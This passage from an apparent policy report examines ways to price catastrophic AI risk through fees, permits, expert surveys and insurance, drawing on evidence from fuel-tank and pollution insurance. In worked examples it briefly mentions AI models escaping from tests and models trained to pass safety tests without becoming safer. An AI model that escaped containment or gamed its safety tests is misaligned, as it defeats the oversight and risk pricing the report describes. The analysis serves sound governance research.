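Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction and then reward the experts who got it right. Trout would therefore pay them using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula:

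$$\text{score} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who gave the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

The average is a geometric mean. Suppose the question is whether a training run has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster.

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who give this answer | 40% | 60% |
| Prediction by those who answer yes | 45% | 55% |
| Prediction by those who answer no | 25% | 75% |
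| Average prediction | 31.6% | 66.2% |
| Score | +0.23 | −0.10 |

Worried experts treat their own view as evidence that others are worried too, so they expect 45% of the group to answer "yes". They also know that less worried colleagues will predict a lower figure, pulling the average prediction below 45%. They therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the average prediction and to score well. By the same reasoning, unworried experts expect "no" to score well. In the example, the unworried experts are wrong, but answering honestly was still their best strategy.

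Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which of 72 terms they recognised. The researchers had made up 24 of the terms. They paid some participants an extra 10 cents for every term they claimed to know, which rewarded lying. Participants who could also win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer of the made-up terms, even with the 10-cent incentive.

AI developers would have far more to gain from lying. If the agency averaged the answers of 100 experts, a developer that reported no risk could lower a $1 billion fee by $10 million. Trout suggests much larger payments for honesty, but to outweigh that gain, a developer would have to expect lying to lose it at least $10 million in survey payments.

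Trout's other solution is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. The developer then can't lower its fee by lying, but the agency has to set the fee without the estimate of the company that knows most about the model. The developer's answers still affect its rivals' fees, so it has a reason to exaggerate the risk instead of understating it. Trout thinks this would help to break up any agreement among developers to report low risks.

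Trout would have independent experts make up most of the respondents, fine anyone who colluded and reward whistleblowers. In one numerical case in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), which studies a related scoring method, collusion was profitable only if at least 28 of 100 respondents took part. Five developers would fall well short of that number, unless many of the independent experts relied on them for funding or jobs.

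Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 methods of this type and concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend using them in policy, mainly because most are so complicated that respondents don't understand how to earn more. The standard theory also assumes that respondents don't care what happens to their answers, but developers who will pay the fee plainly do. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites a laboratory experiment on a similar method in which people told the truth more often when they received a fixed payment instead.

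A simpler method might work better. Lehmann describes an experiment with 1,284 people in which some participants earned more for correctly predicting the forecasts of a group of proven forecasters. These participants made significantly more accurate estimates than people without this incentive. Developers could still lie, but everyone would understand the rules. Neither method can correct a mistake that most experts honestly share.

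### Returning the fees as research money

Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a method called quadratic funding. Developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds more money to projects with many supporters. If the developers contribute *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

$$\left(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\dots\right)^2$$

If five developers give $1 million each, the project receives $25 million, of which the government pays $20 million. If one developer gives the whole $5 million, the government adds nothing. Research that helps the whole industry therefore gets the most public money, which makes up for developers' reluctance to pay for work that rivals can copy.

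A developer could cheat by splitting its $5 million among five front companies and collecting the $20 million subsidy. Trout acknowledges that the scheme needs defences against this. Developers could also stay within the rules but favour projects that improve their products over work on rare disasters. Trout expects the fees to prevent this because only research that reduces the surveyed risks would make future runs cheaper. This seems plausible only if the experts notice the improvement and lower their estimates.

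### Rationing risk with permits

Permits would limit the total risk, which a fee doesn't do because developers in a race may pay it and carry on. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a market modelled on the EU's carbon trading system. A regulator would cap the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits for it. Outside evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Developers could trade permits, and random audits would catch cheating.

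Suppose the cap is 100 permits, and developers A and B each want to train a model that uses 40 units of computing power. A has good safeguards and a multiplier of 1, so it needs 40 permits. B has a multiplier of 2 and needs 80, which would put the total 20 over the cap. If B improves its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.5, it needs only 60, and both runs can go ahead. At $10 million a permit, B also saves $200 million on permits.

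The cap limits computing power, so it limits danger only if the multipliers are right. Christoph admits that "compute is not harm". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that regulators shouldn't base high-stakes decisions directly on training compute. Developers might also split up a training run to stay below the size at which they need permits. As algorithms improve, the same 100 units would produce more capable models every year, though Trout's adjustment for effective compute would help.

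Other proposals use the same tools for different purposes. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would limit the computing power used to run models for consumers, but not to train them, to make AI more efficient. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats risk as a budget that one developer divides among its model's capabilities. A developer that wanted to improve its model's coding could allocate more of its permitted risk to cyberattacks and less to other harms, without trading with anyone.

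The purest permit scheme would ration the probability of catastrophe, as in the old suggestion of giving every living person a tiny permitted chance of causing one. Suppose a regulator allows a total risk of 0.1% a year and gives five developers 0.02% each. One of them claims to have cut its risk to 0.01% and sells the other 0.01% to a rival. If its true risk is still 0.05%, the trade makes the world more dangerous, although the official total hasn't changed. Experience wouldn't expose the mistake quickly, because the chance of getting through a decade without a disaster is about 99% at a risk of 0.1% a year and still about 90% at 1% a year.

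A fixed total works for carbon because a regulator can measure each company's emissions and add them up. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar unit for AI, the extra harm a model is expected to cause each year. To calculate it, they multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the harm a successful attack would do, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

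Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers launch 10,000 cyberattacks a year, 1% succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million. If a model raises the number of attacks to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, the total becomes $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. If publishing the model's weights doubled its effect, it would add $160 million.

This unit is still too uncertain to trade. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose their own illustrative values for the model's effects. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. A regulator therefore couldn't tell how many permits for cyber risk should equal one for biological risk, and a market that traded both might let developers exchange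 a well-understood danger for a worse one.

Even with a good unit, permits for some activities should not be sold. *CENTRY* requires an organisation to check that a use of AI is legal before setting a risk budget for it. Without a similar rule for permits, a rich developer could buy enough of them to train a model that nobody should train.

### Who estimates the risk, and when developers pay

| Proposal | Who estimates the probability | When developers pay |
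|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages | A jury, after hearing experts | After a smaller accident |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody officially, though each developer has a reason to judge its rivals | After a disaster that bankrupts the responsible developer |
| Government fee | Surveyed experts, including developers | Before each training run |
| Risk-weighted permits | Evaluators, through the multiplier | Before each training run, if they have to buy permits |

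When developers pay later, whoever sets the amount can know more about the danger, but the money is more likely to come too late. Shared liability needs no official estimate of the probability of harm, but it can't make anyone pay for the risk of extinction. Punitive damages can make developers pay for that risk, but only if a smaller accident happens first. A fee or permit doesn't require an earlier accident, so developers would pay even for a danger that gave no warning.

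A legislature could combine a modest fee for every large training run with punitive damages after a near miss. Courts would then have to subtract the fee from *N*, or the developer would pay twice for the same risk. In the clinical trial example, a $200 million fee would reduce *N* from $1 billion to $800 million and the punitive damages from $10 billion to $8 billion. The developer's expected cost would still be $1 billion, but it would pay a fifth of that before any near miss.

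## What insurers can and cannot price

Under an insurance mandate, insurers have to estimate how likely a disaster is, and they usually do so by counting past claims.

### From past claims to a premium

An insurer looks separately at *frequency*, the number of claims in a year, and *severity*, the size of each claim. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from the simplest model of this kind, in which claims arrive at random but at a steady average rate. If *N* claims arrive in a year, the total bill is

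$$X = Z_1+Z_2+\dots+Z_N$$

where each *Z* is the size of one claim. As long as the size of claims doesn't depend on their number, the expected bill is the average number multiplied by the average size.

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with a one-in-fifty chance of a $20,000 crash. It expects 2,000 claims totaling $40 million. Luck will rarely move that total by more than about 4%, so the insurer can charge each driver $400 plus expenses. If the price is wrong, the insurer will find out within a year or two.

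Suppose an insurer sells a $2 billion policy to each of five frontier developers, and each has a 1% yearly chance of a disaster that uses up the whole limit. Expected claims are $100 million a year. But in about 95% of years the insurer pays nothing, and in the rest it pays at least $2 billion. It needs far more capital than a car insurer for each dollar of expected claims, and it may wait decades to learn whether 1% was right.

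The five disasters could also happen together, for instance if attackers found one method that defeated every developer's safeguards. If all five policies paid out in the same 1% of years, expected claims would still be $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists independent losses and a bounded maximum loss among its criteria for an insurable risk. Insurers can cap the loss on each contract with a policy limit, but they can't make the losses independent by contract. The problem is worse for insurers of the businesses that use AI, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

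Past claims also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Last year's claims therefore come from weaker agents doing different work.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without an insured catastrophe, which makes 20 developer-years. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Statisticians conventionally take as an upper bound the value of *p* that would produce the record only 5% of the time:

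$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 13.9\%$$

The expected loss on a $2 billion policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to about $280 million a year. More years without a loss would narrow this range, but slowly.

| Clean developer-years | Time this takes five developers | Upper bound on the yearly risk | Highest expected loss on $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 years | 13.9% | $278 million |
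| 100 | 20 years | 3.0% | $59 million |
| 500 | 100 years | 0.6% | $12 million |
| 3,000 | 600 years | 0.1% | $2 million |

In this report's worked example, a developer that spent nothing on safety had a 1% yearly risk of disaster, and one that spent $150 million had a 0.05% risk. Five careless developers would have an 82% chance of getting through four years without a disaster, compared with 99% for five careful ones. An insurer can therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind it is insuring. Even this calculation overstates how much the insurer can learn, because it assumes that the risk stays the same for all 20 developer-years while the models keep changing.

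The insurer has to start from its own judgment, and 20 clean years hardly correct it. If the insurer starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the clean record lowers its estimate to about 4.5%, an expected loss of $91 million a year. If it starts with a fairly confident estimate of 0.1%, the record leaves that estimate almost unchanged, and the expected loss is $2 million a year.

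At the lower end of Trout's price range, the premium is 6% of the limit. If half of the premium goes to claims, this implies a yearly risk of 3%. Five developers with that risk would have a slightly better than even chance of all going four years without a claim, so nobody could use that record to show that the price was too high.

### How insurers priced four other catastrophes

Insurers have sold cover for rare disasters before, and Trout uses four cases to argue that they do it well when they know what they are covering. The main measure is the *loss ratio*, or claims paid divided by premiums earned. Insurers usually aim for 40–60%, and a ratio above 90% means they charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year.

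In cyber insurance, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 caused insured losses of $60 million and $3 billion, respectively. The industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed steady until 2019. The CrowdStrike software failure of 2024 cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, again with no large rise in premiums according to early reports. But loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums after an unexpected surge in ransomware (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*).

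Trout blames the pandemic for the surge. People suddenly had to work from home on poorly secured systems, and criminals exploited their fear and their dependence on official advice. On this view, cyber insurers priced cyber risk correctly but failed to foresee a pandemic. However, Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge to 2019 and 2020, so it seems to have begun before COVID-19. Cyber insurers also knew about ransomware and sold cover for it.

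The good result in 2017 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of NotPetya's cost fell outside cyber insurance. The drug company Merck pursued a $1.4 billion claim under its property policies. Insurers also have not yet faced a cyber catastrophe of the size they fear. Trout cites a 2023 estimate that a once-in-250-years event in the United States would cause $30 billion in insured losses, ten times those from NotPetya.

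Life insurers include epidemics in their models, and European solvency rules make them hold capital against them, so they came through COVID-19 fairly well. But insurers that covered businesses for income lost during a closure took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

The nuclear case is Trout's best evidence. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about one accident with core damage in every 400 reactor-years. The most recent government study at the time, published in 1975, had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

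At one accident per 400 reactor-years, today's 95 US reactors would have one about every four years, yet there has been none since Three Mile Island in 1979. The insurers' figure could still have been right for its time, because Trout reports that critical safety incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. But the study inferred that figure from the insurers' price, and part of the price may have been a charge for uncertainty, as with the 6% premium for AI. If so, the insurers thought the risk was lower than the study suggests.

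Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks of 11 September caused $32.5 billion of insured losses out of about $80 billion in total damage. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

### Whether insurers really price known risks well

Trout concludes that insurers competently price "known unknowns", risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, but not risks they never considered. This conclusion depends heavily on how one sorts the cases. Terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars before 2001, and insurers understood pandemics well enough to model them for life policies. If a risk counts as recognised only when insurers priced it properly, no case can contradict the rule. Insurers' awareness of AI-assisted bioterrorism doesn't show that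 they can price it, since they also knew about terrorism in 2000 and failed to price it properly.

Trout acknowledges that exclusions and policy limits also protected cyber and nuclear insurers from their own mistakes. Adjusted for inflation, the nuclear pool's maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957, so its profits show only that it can price the first part of an accident's losses.

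Pricing the first slice of losses may be enough for a risk budget. An insurer with a $2 billion policy needs to know how likely a disaster of at least $2 billion is, but not how much worse it might get. But the premium then doesn't reflect larger losses. A developer whose model might cause a $2 billion accident pays the same as one whose model might cause a $100 billion accident, if the two are equally likely.

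Every cyber insurer now recognises the risk of AI-assisted hacking, yet the rating agency Moody's finds that premiums are falling while such attacks accelerate, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*. Several reinsurers and brokers worry that competition for customers will lead insurers to relax their standards. Prices may have been too high before, as the 32.4% loss ratio in 2017 suggests, but if they weren't, insurers are now underpricing the risk.

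### Pricing all developers or pricing one

An insurer can stay profitable without knowing which of its customers are dangerous. Suppose one of five developers has a 1% yearly risk of disaster, the other four each have a 0.05% risk, and each holds a $2 billion policy. Expected claims are $20 million a year for the riskier developer and $1 million for each safer one, for a total of $24 million. If the insurer charges each developer $9.6 million a year, it collects $48 million and has an expected loss ratio of 50%.

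At this flat price, the careless developer pays less than half of its own expected claims, while each careful developer pays nearly ten times its own. If the careless developer spent $150 million to become as safe as the others, the flat premium would eventually fall to $2 million. Each of the five developers would then save $7.6 million a year, although only one had paid for the improvement.

Schwarcz and Wolff argue that most cyber insurers still set premiums by a company's revenue and industry because they can't tell how good its security is. Insurers send out long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully answer that it encrypts its data even if it does so badly, or that it uses two-step logins even if it has missed some old accounts. Some insurers wanted to look more closely, but brokers and customers pressured them to keep the process simple.

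Insurers also learned little from claims about which precautions work. The lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims could use that record in court. Attackers also change their methods, so the best defence may change from one year to the next. Schwarcz and Wolff expect all these problems to be at least as bad for AI, where experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

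Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price an individual developer's technology, but argues that even crude prices restrain how much developers deploy, as the flat premium did in the worked example. If an insurer charges $100,000 a year per million users, a developer whose new product adds 100 million users pays $10 million more a year.

This reply is fair for risks that grow with use, but weaker for catastrophes. A terrorist needs only one account, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no customers yet. The charge is also small for a rich company, since $10 million is less than five hours of sales at the revenue reported for Anthropic in early 2026.

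Trout's better reply is that insurers don't have to rely on price. They can refuse to cover a developer that lacks certain protections, just as many cyber insurers now require two-step logins. Trout adds that cyber insurers have started scanning customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host them, instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. Even if insurers can enforce such conditions, the conditions may not have made anyone safer.

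Nuclear insurers price each customer separately. Their inspectors visit every site and give it a rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. According to Trout, these ratings are consistent with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. A mandate for frontier developers would create a market more like nuclear insurance than cyber insurance, with a handful of customers, very large policies and a single pool with no competitors to undercut it. But a reactor changes little between inspections, whereas a developer may release several models in that time.

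### Counting incidents instead of disasters

Nuclear insurers could also learn from accidents that hurt nobody, because a reactor core can be damaged without harming anyone outside the plant. AI insurers could count serious incidents in the same way. Suppose the five developers report four cases in 20 developer-years in which a model escaped from a test, and experts judge that one escape in 100 would lead to a $2 billion disaster. The yearly risk for each developer is then

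$$\frac{4}{20}\times\frac{1}{100}=0.2\%$$

and the expected loss on its policy is $4 million. The one in 100 is still a guess, but the insurer can now observe half of the calculation, and it will notice if escapes become more common.

To price AI risk, insurers need data on incidents. The voluntary federal database that CSIS recommends would help, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their claims data, as they already do for cyberattacks. Insurers also compare the number of incidents with the amount of AI use. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third.

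Incident data has two serious weaknesses as a basis for pricing AI risk. First, people may not know AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a hacker uses a chatbot to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and the insurer may never learn of the chatbot's role. Second, old incidents are a poor guide to how bad new ones can get. The incidents that Trout and colleagues list go from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

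### Writing the disaster first

Insurers can also price events that have never happened by describing them in detail. In 2024, under its terrorism insurance programme, the US government had insurers estimate what they would owe for property damage, closed businesses and injured workers if a car bomb in Atlanta spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Carpenter and colleagues quote the instructions, which specify the street corner, the time of day and the wind speed.

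This exercise helps estimate severity, but the quoted instructions don't include estimating how likely the bomb is. Carpenter and colleagues would add that step for AI. One team would write detailed disaster scenarios, and independent underwriters would assign each one a probability and a cost. The teams would repeat this regularly, so that someone would gradually have at least tried to price events nobody had previously imagined. Describing a scenario in detail can also lower its estimated probability, because it may show how many unlikely things would have to go wrong.

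Modelling of AI disasters has begun, but insurers make little use of it so far. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the modelling company CyberCube by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, divides these disasters into six families of events. For cyber insurance as a whole, CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* gives a 25% chance that loss ratios will rise 10 percentage points above plan and a 10% chance that they will rise 20 points above it. But Artemis reports that insurers still treat AI as something that increases existing cyber losses, not as a separate kind of risk.

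### Turning test results into probabilities

The most detailed published risk models start from what an AI system can do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation, but with a single figure for the number of attacks.

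Nine security experts estimated how these numbers would change for ransomware attacks on small businesses if criminals had an AI that could solve particular test problems. The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. Because the total risk is calculated by multiplying these numbers, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased it could differ by more than a factor of ten.

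Someone who guesses double the true value for each of the model's four numbers ends up with a total 16 times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the inputs are also out of date because their "state of the art" is from October 2025. Six months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues say could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

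*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies a similar method to lone attackers who make a virus and start an epidemic. Righetti starts with the number of people in the world with relevant training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would get past the police and other defences, how many would try, and how often an attack would turn into an epidemic. Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic without help from AI at 0.15% a year.

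The report's higher estimate assumes that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus like influenza and helps attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0% if nobody adds new safeguards. This means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave a median estimate of 0.6%.

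The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

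In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted real laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of those with access to AI would complete the three main tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. An insurer that relied on the written test would have concluded that AI was more dangerous than expected, while one that relied on the trial would have concluded that it was less dangerous.

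The table shows what these forecasts would mean for an insurer that had to pay out a full $2 billion policy whenever such an epidemic happened.

| Forecast | Central estimate per year | Range | Expected claims on $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, no AI help | 0.15% | 0.02–1.4% | $0.4 million to $28 million |
| Righetti, capable AI without new safeguards | 1.0% | 0.15–13% | $3 million to $260 million |
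| Reviewers of the same scenario | 0.6% | 0.1–3.3% | $2 million to $66 million |
| Parry and colleagues, before the trial results | 0.3% | 0.005–1% | $0.1 million to $20 million |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the last range covers only the middle half of the forecasters and their forecast includes laboratory accidents. The central estimates are within a factor of seven of each other, which is closer than one might expect, but the ranges are so wide that the highest figure is almost as high as the $280 million that a clean record of 20 developer-years allows.

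Better evidence narrows the disagreement. After the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study saw the trial results and each other's answers, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% and their range became much narrower. An insurer could then add less to its price for uncertainty, though this doesn't prove that the forecasts had become more accurate.

These figures describe the worldwide risk from all AI models combined. To price one developer's policy, an insurer would also have to estimate the probability that the attacker used that developer's model and that a court would hold the developer liable.

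### Testing the developer's own model

An insurer can compare developers by testing their models directly. Trout points out that AI is much easier to stress-test than a nuclear plant, and Trout and colleagues suggest using the scores in place of past claims when setting prices. Testing also produces data much faster. It would take five developers 600 years to show that the yearly risk of catastrophe is below 0.1%, but a tester can quickly try 3,000 dangerous requests. If the model refuses them all, the same formula puts the failure rate below 0.1% per request.

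But a failure rate per request isn't a yearly probability of disaster. If attackers made a million requests, a failure rate just below 0.1% could give them nearly 1,000 successes. The formula also assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the same pool, but real attackers would look for the weak spot and keep using it.

Test scores may be more useful for dividing the total premium among developers than for setting it. Suppose an insurer charges five developers $600 million in total, which is 6% of five $2 billion limits, and splits it in proportion to how badly each one does in tests. If one developer's score were four times as bad as each of the others', it would pay $300 million and the others would pay $75 million each. If it then improved its score to match theirs, its premium would fall to $120 million. That would save it $180 million a year, more than the $150 million cost of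 precautions in the worked example.

The incentive works even if $600 million is far too much for the true risk, as long as the tests rank the developers correctly. With this much money at stake, a developer might train its model to pass the tests without making it any safer, so the insurer would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often.

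## What insurance and financial requirements have done to safety elsewhere

Insurance can make a company less careful, through moral hazard, or more careful, if the insurer supervises it well. Other industries have decades of experience with both effects, and legal scholars disagree about which is usually stronger.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do a regulator's work, because they have to find out how accidents happen and which precautions are worth their cost, and can enforce those precautions through the policy. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers seldom reduce harm this way. One of their objections is that if an insurer pays an engineer to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the now safer factory a lower premium and may win its business. According to Trout, even the sceptics accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm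 and that specialist insurers can be good at it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers have a reason to reduce accidents, even though accidents are why people buy insurance. Once an insurer has set the premium, it keeps whatever it saves on claims. Lower risk also lets it cut prices and win customers, and large companies often buy a policy partly for the safety advice. Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat have argued that insurers sometimes increase risk on purpose to keep up demand, though other scholars dispute this.

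Insurers have several ways to make their customers safer:

- Inspection: nuclear insurers send engineers to power plants.
- Conditions of cover: cyber insurers require two-step logins.
- Pricing: the owner of an old steel fuel tank pays more than the owner of a new one.
- Refusal: insurers excluded losses from the Y2K computer bug, which pushed customers to fix their systems.
- Safety research: motor insurers developed crash tests long before the US road safety agency did.

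Insurers' contribution to the best-known safety gains is hard to measure. Trout credits them with part of the 90% fall in US road deaths per mile over the twentieth century, and with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, after new laws had made employers liable for injuries. But cars, roads and factories also changed in many other ways over those years. A few studies come closer to isolating insurers' contribution by comparing similar companies under different rules.

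### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Since the late 1980s, US rules have required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak, usually with $1 million of cover. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that took on this risk for a flat fee, typically $100 per tank per year. A filling station with a rusting steel tank paid the same as one with a new fibreglass tank, and fuel taxes covered most of the funds' costs. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

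Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks, and some refused to cover the worst ones. One large insurer's basic price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more than a single-walled one, and over 30 years it saved its owner premiums with a present value of more than $5,300.

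Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites per year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to replace or protect old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues estimate that this extra drop meant about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

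That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and so had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.51. The actual rate was 27% lower than that, which is still a large effect and means about 2,000 leaks were prevented instead of 3,200.

Careful owners probably didn't just choose private insurance, because nearly everyone used a state fund where one existed. Stations also closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois. Owners had little to gain by hiding leaks, since the fine was $11,000 a day, regulators required a check for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank, and buyers usually tested a site before buying it. Yin and colleagues credit the premiums, which gave owners a reason to close or replace their worst tanks before the tanks leaked.

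Because the comparison is between two kinds of insurance, it supports charging by risk instead of a flat fee, but it doesn't show whether insured stations were safer than they would have been without insurance. For AI, it is mainly evidence against a government fund or compulsory pool that charges careful and careless developers the same.

The state funds could also limit what they paid owners who had broken the technical rules, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that they didn't always do so. Owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and withholding it would have left the ground polluted. A government backstop for AI would face similar pressure to pay after a disaster.

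Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, explain why insurance might prevent leaks better than ordinary enforcement. Small firms can escape a fine by going bankrupt after a leak, and they ignore rules requiring them to manage the risk beforehand. An insurer collects its premium before anything leaks, so the firm can't use bankruptcy to avoid that cost. Boomhower's results from Texas, where small drillers left the industry once they had to post bonds, fit this explanation.

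### Pollution insurance in China

Studies of pollution insurance in China have had mixed results. In *New evidence of moral hazard*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2022) used the fact that China's insurance policies reached some firms earlier than others to estimate the effect of the insurance. They found that it significantly reduced firms' efforts to treat water pollution, though less so where the authorities supervised firms strictly. Trout cites a 2023 study by Beibei Shi and colleagues as evidence of a weak benefit at best.

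Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China*, found that requiring electroplating and circuit-board firms in Shenzhen to buy insurance reduced their violations by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72%. They compared the change in these firms' violations with the changes in other industries and in a neighbouring city that had no mandate.

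Only about half of the firms bought the required insurance, yet the uninsured ones improved too. Cassidy and colleagues think this was because firms expected to need insurance eventually and knew its price would depend on their record. In the 2024 version of their paper, insured firms committed about 0.09 more violations a year than uninsured ones, and the evidence suggested moral hazard was the reason.

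These figures imply that the average firm went from about 0.67 violations a year to 0.19. If half the firms were insured and all had started at the same rate, the uninsured firms would have fallen to about 0.14 and the insured to about 0.23. So having cover made firms somewhat less careful, but the prospect of paying for a bad record had a much larger effect.

A legislature could use the same effect with AI developers by announcing an insurance mandate two years ahead and telling insurers to base the first premiums on incidents in the meantime. Developers would then have a reason to improve safety before they bought a policy. They would also have a reason to leave incidents unrecorded, so the law would need to make reporting compulsory from the day of the announcement.

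The earlier pollution studies may conflict because insurance helps when its price depends on something the customer can change. This explanation is tentative, because the studies cover different industries and measure different things. Trout suggests instead that insurance works for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and tank leaks, and works badly for frequent small pollution. That fits the evidence less well, because violations in Shenzhen were frequent and the mandate still cut them sharply. Tank leaks were also hardly catastrophic. Six or seven of every hundred Michigan sites leaked each year, at an average cleanup cost of $125,000.

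### Drivers, reactors and police forces

In a 2004 study of road deaths, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard as more drivers bought insurance, according to Trout. Requiring drivers to carry insurance may therefore help crash victims get paid but also cause more crashes.

Other research on drivers is less discouraging. In some US states, people injured in a crash claim from their own insurer, regardless of who was at fault. Studies comparing these states with the rest have found no conclusive evidence that the system increases accidents. Trout also cites a 2021 study by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer. These drivers were already safer than average, so monitoring might do less for those who refused it. Voluntary insurance could likewise attract mainly the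 AI developers who are already careful.

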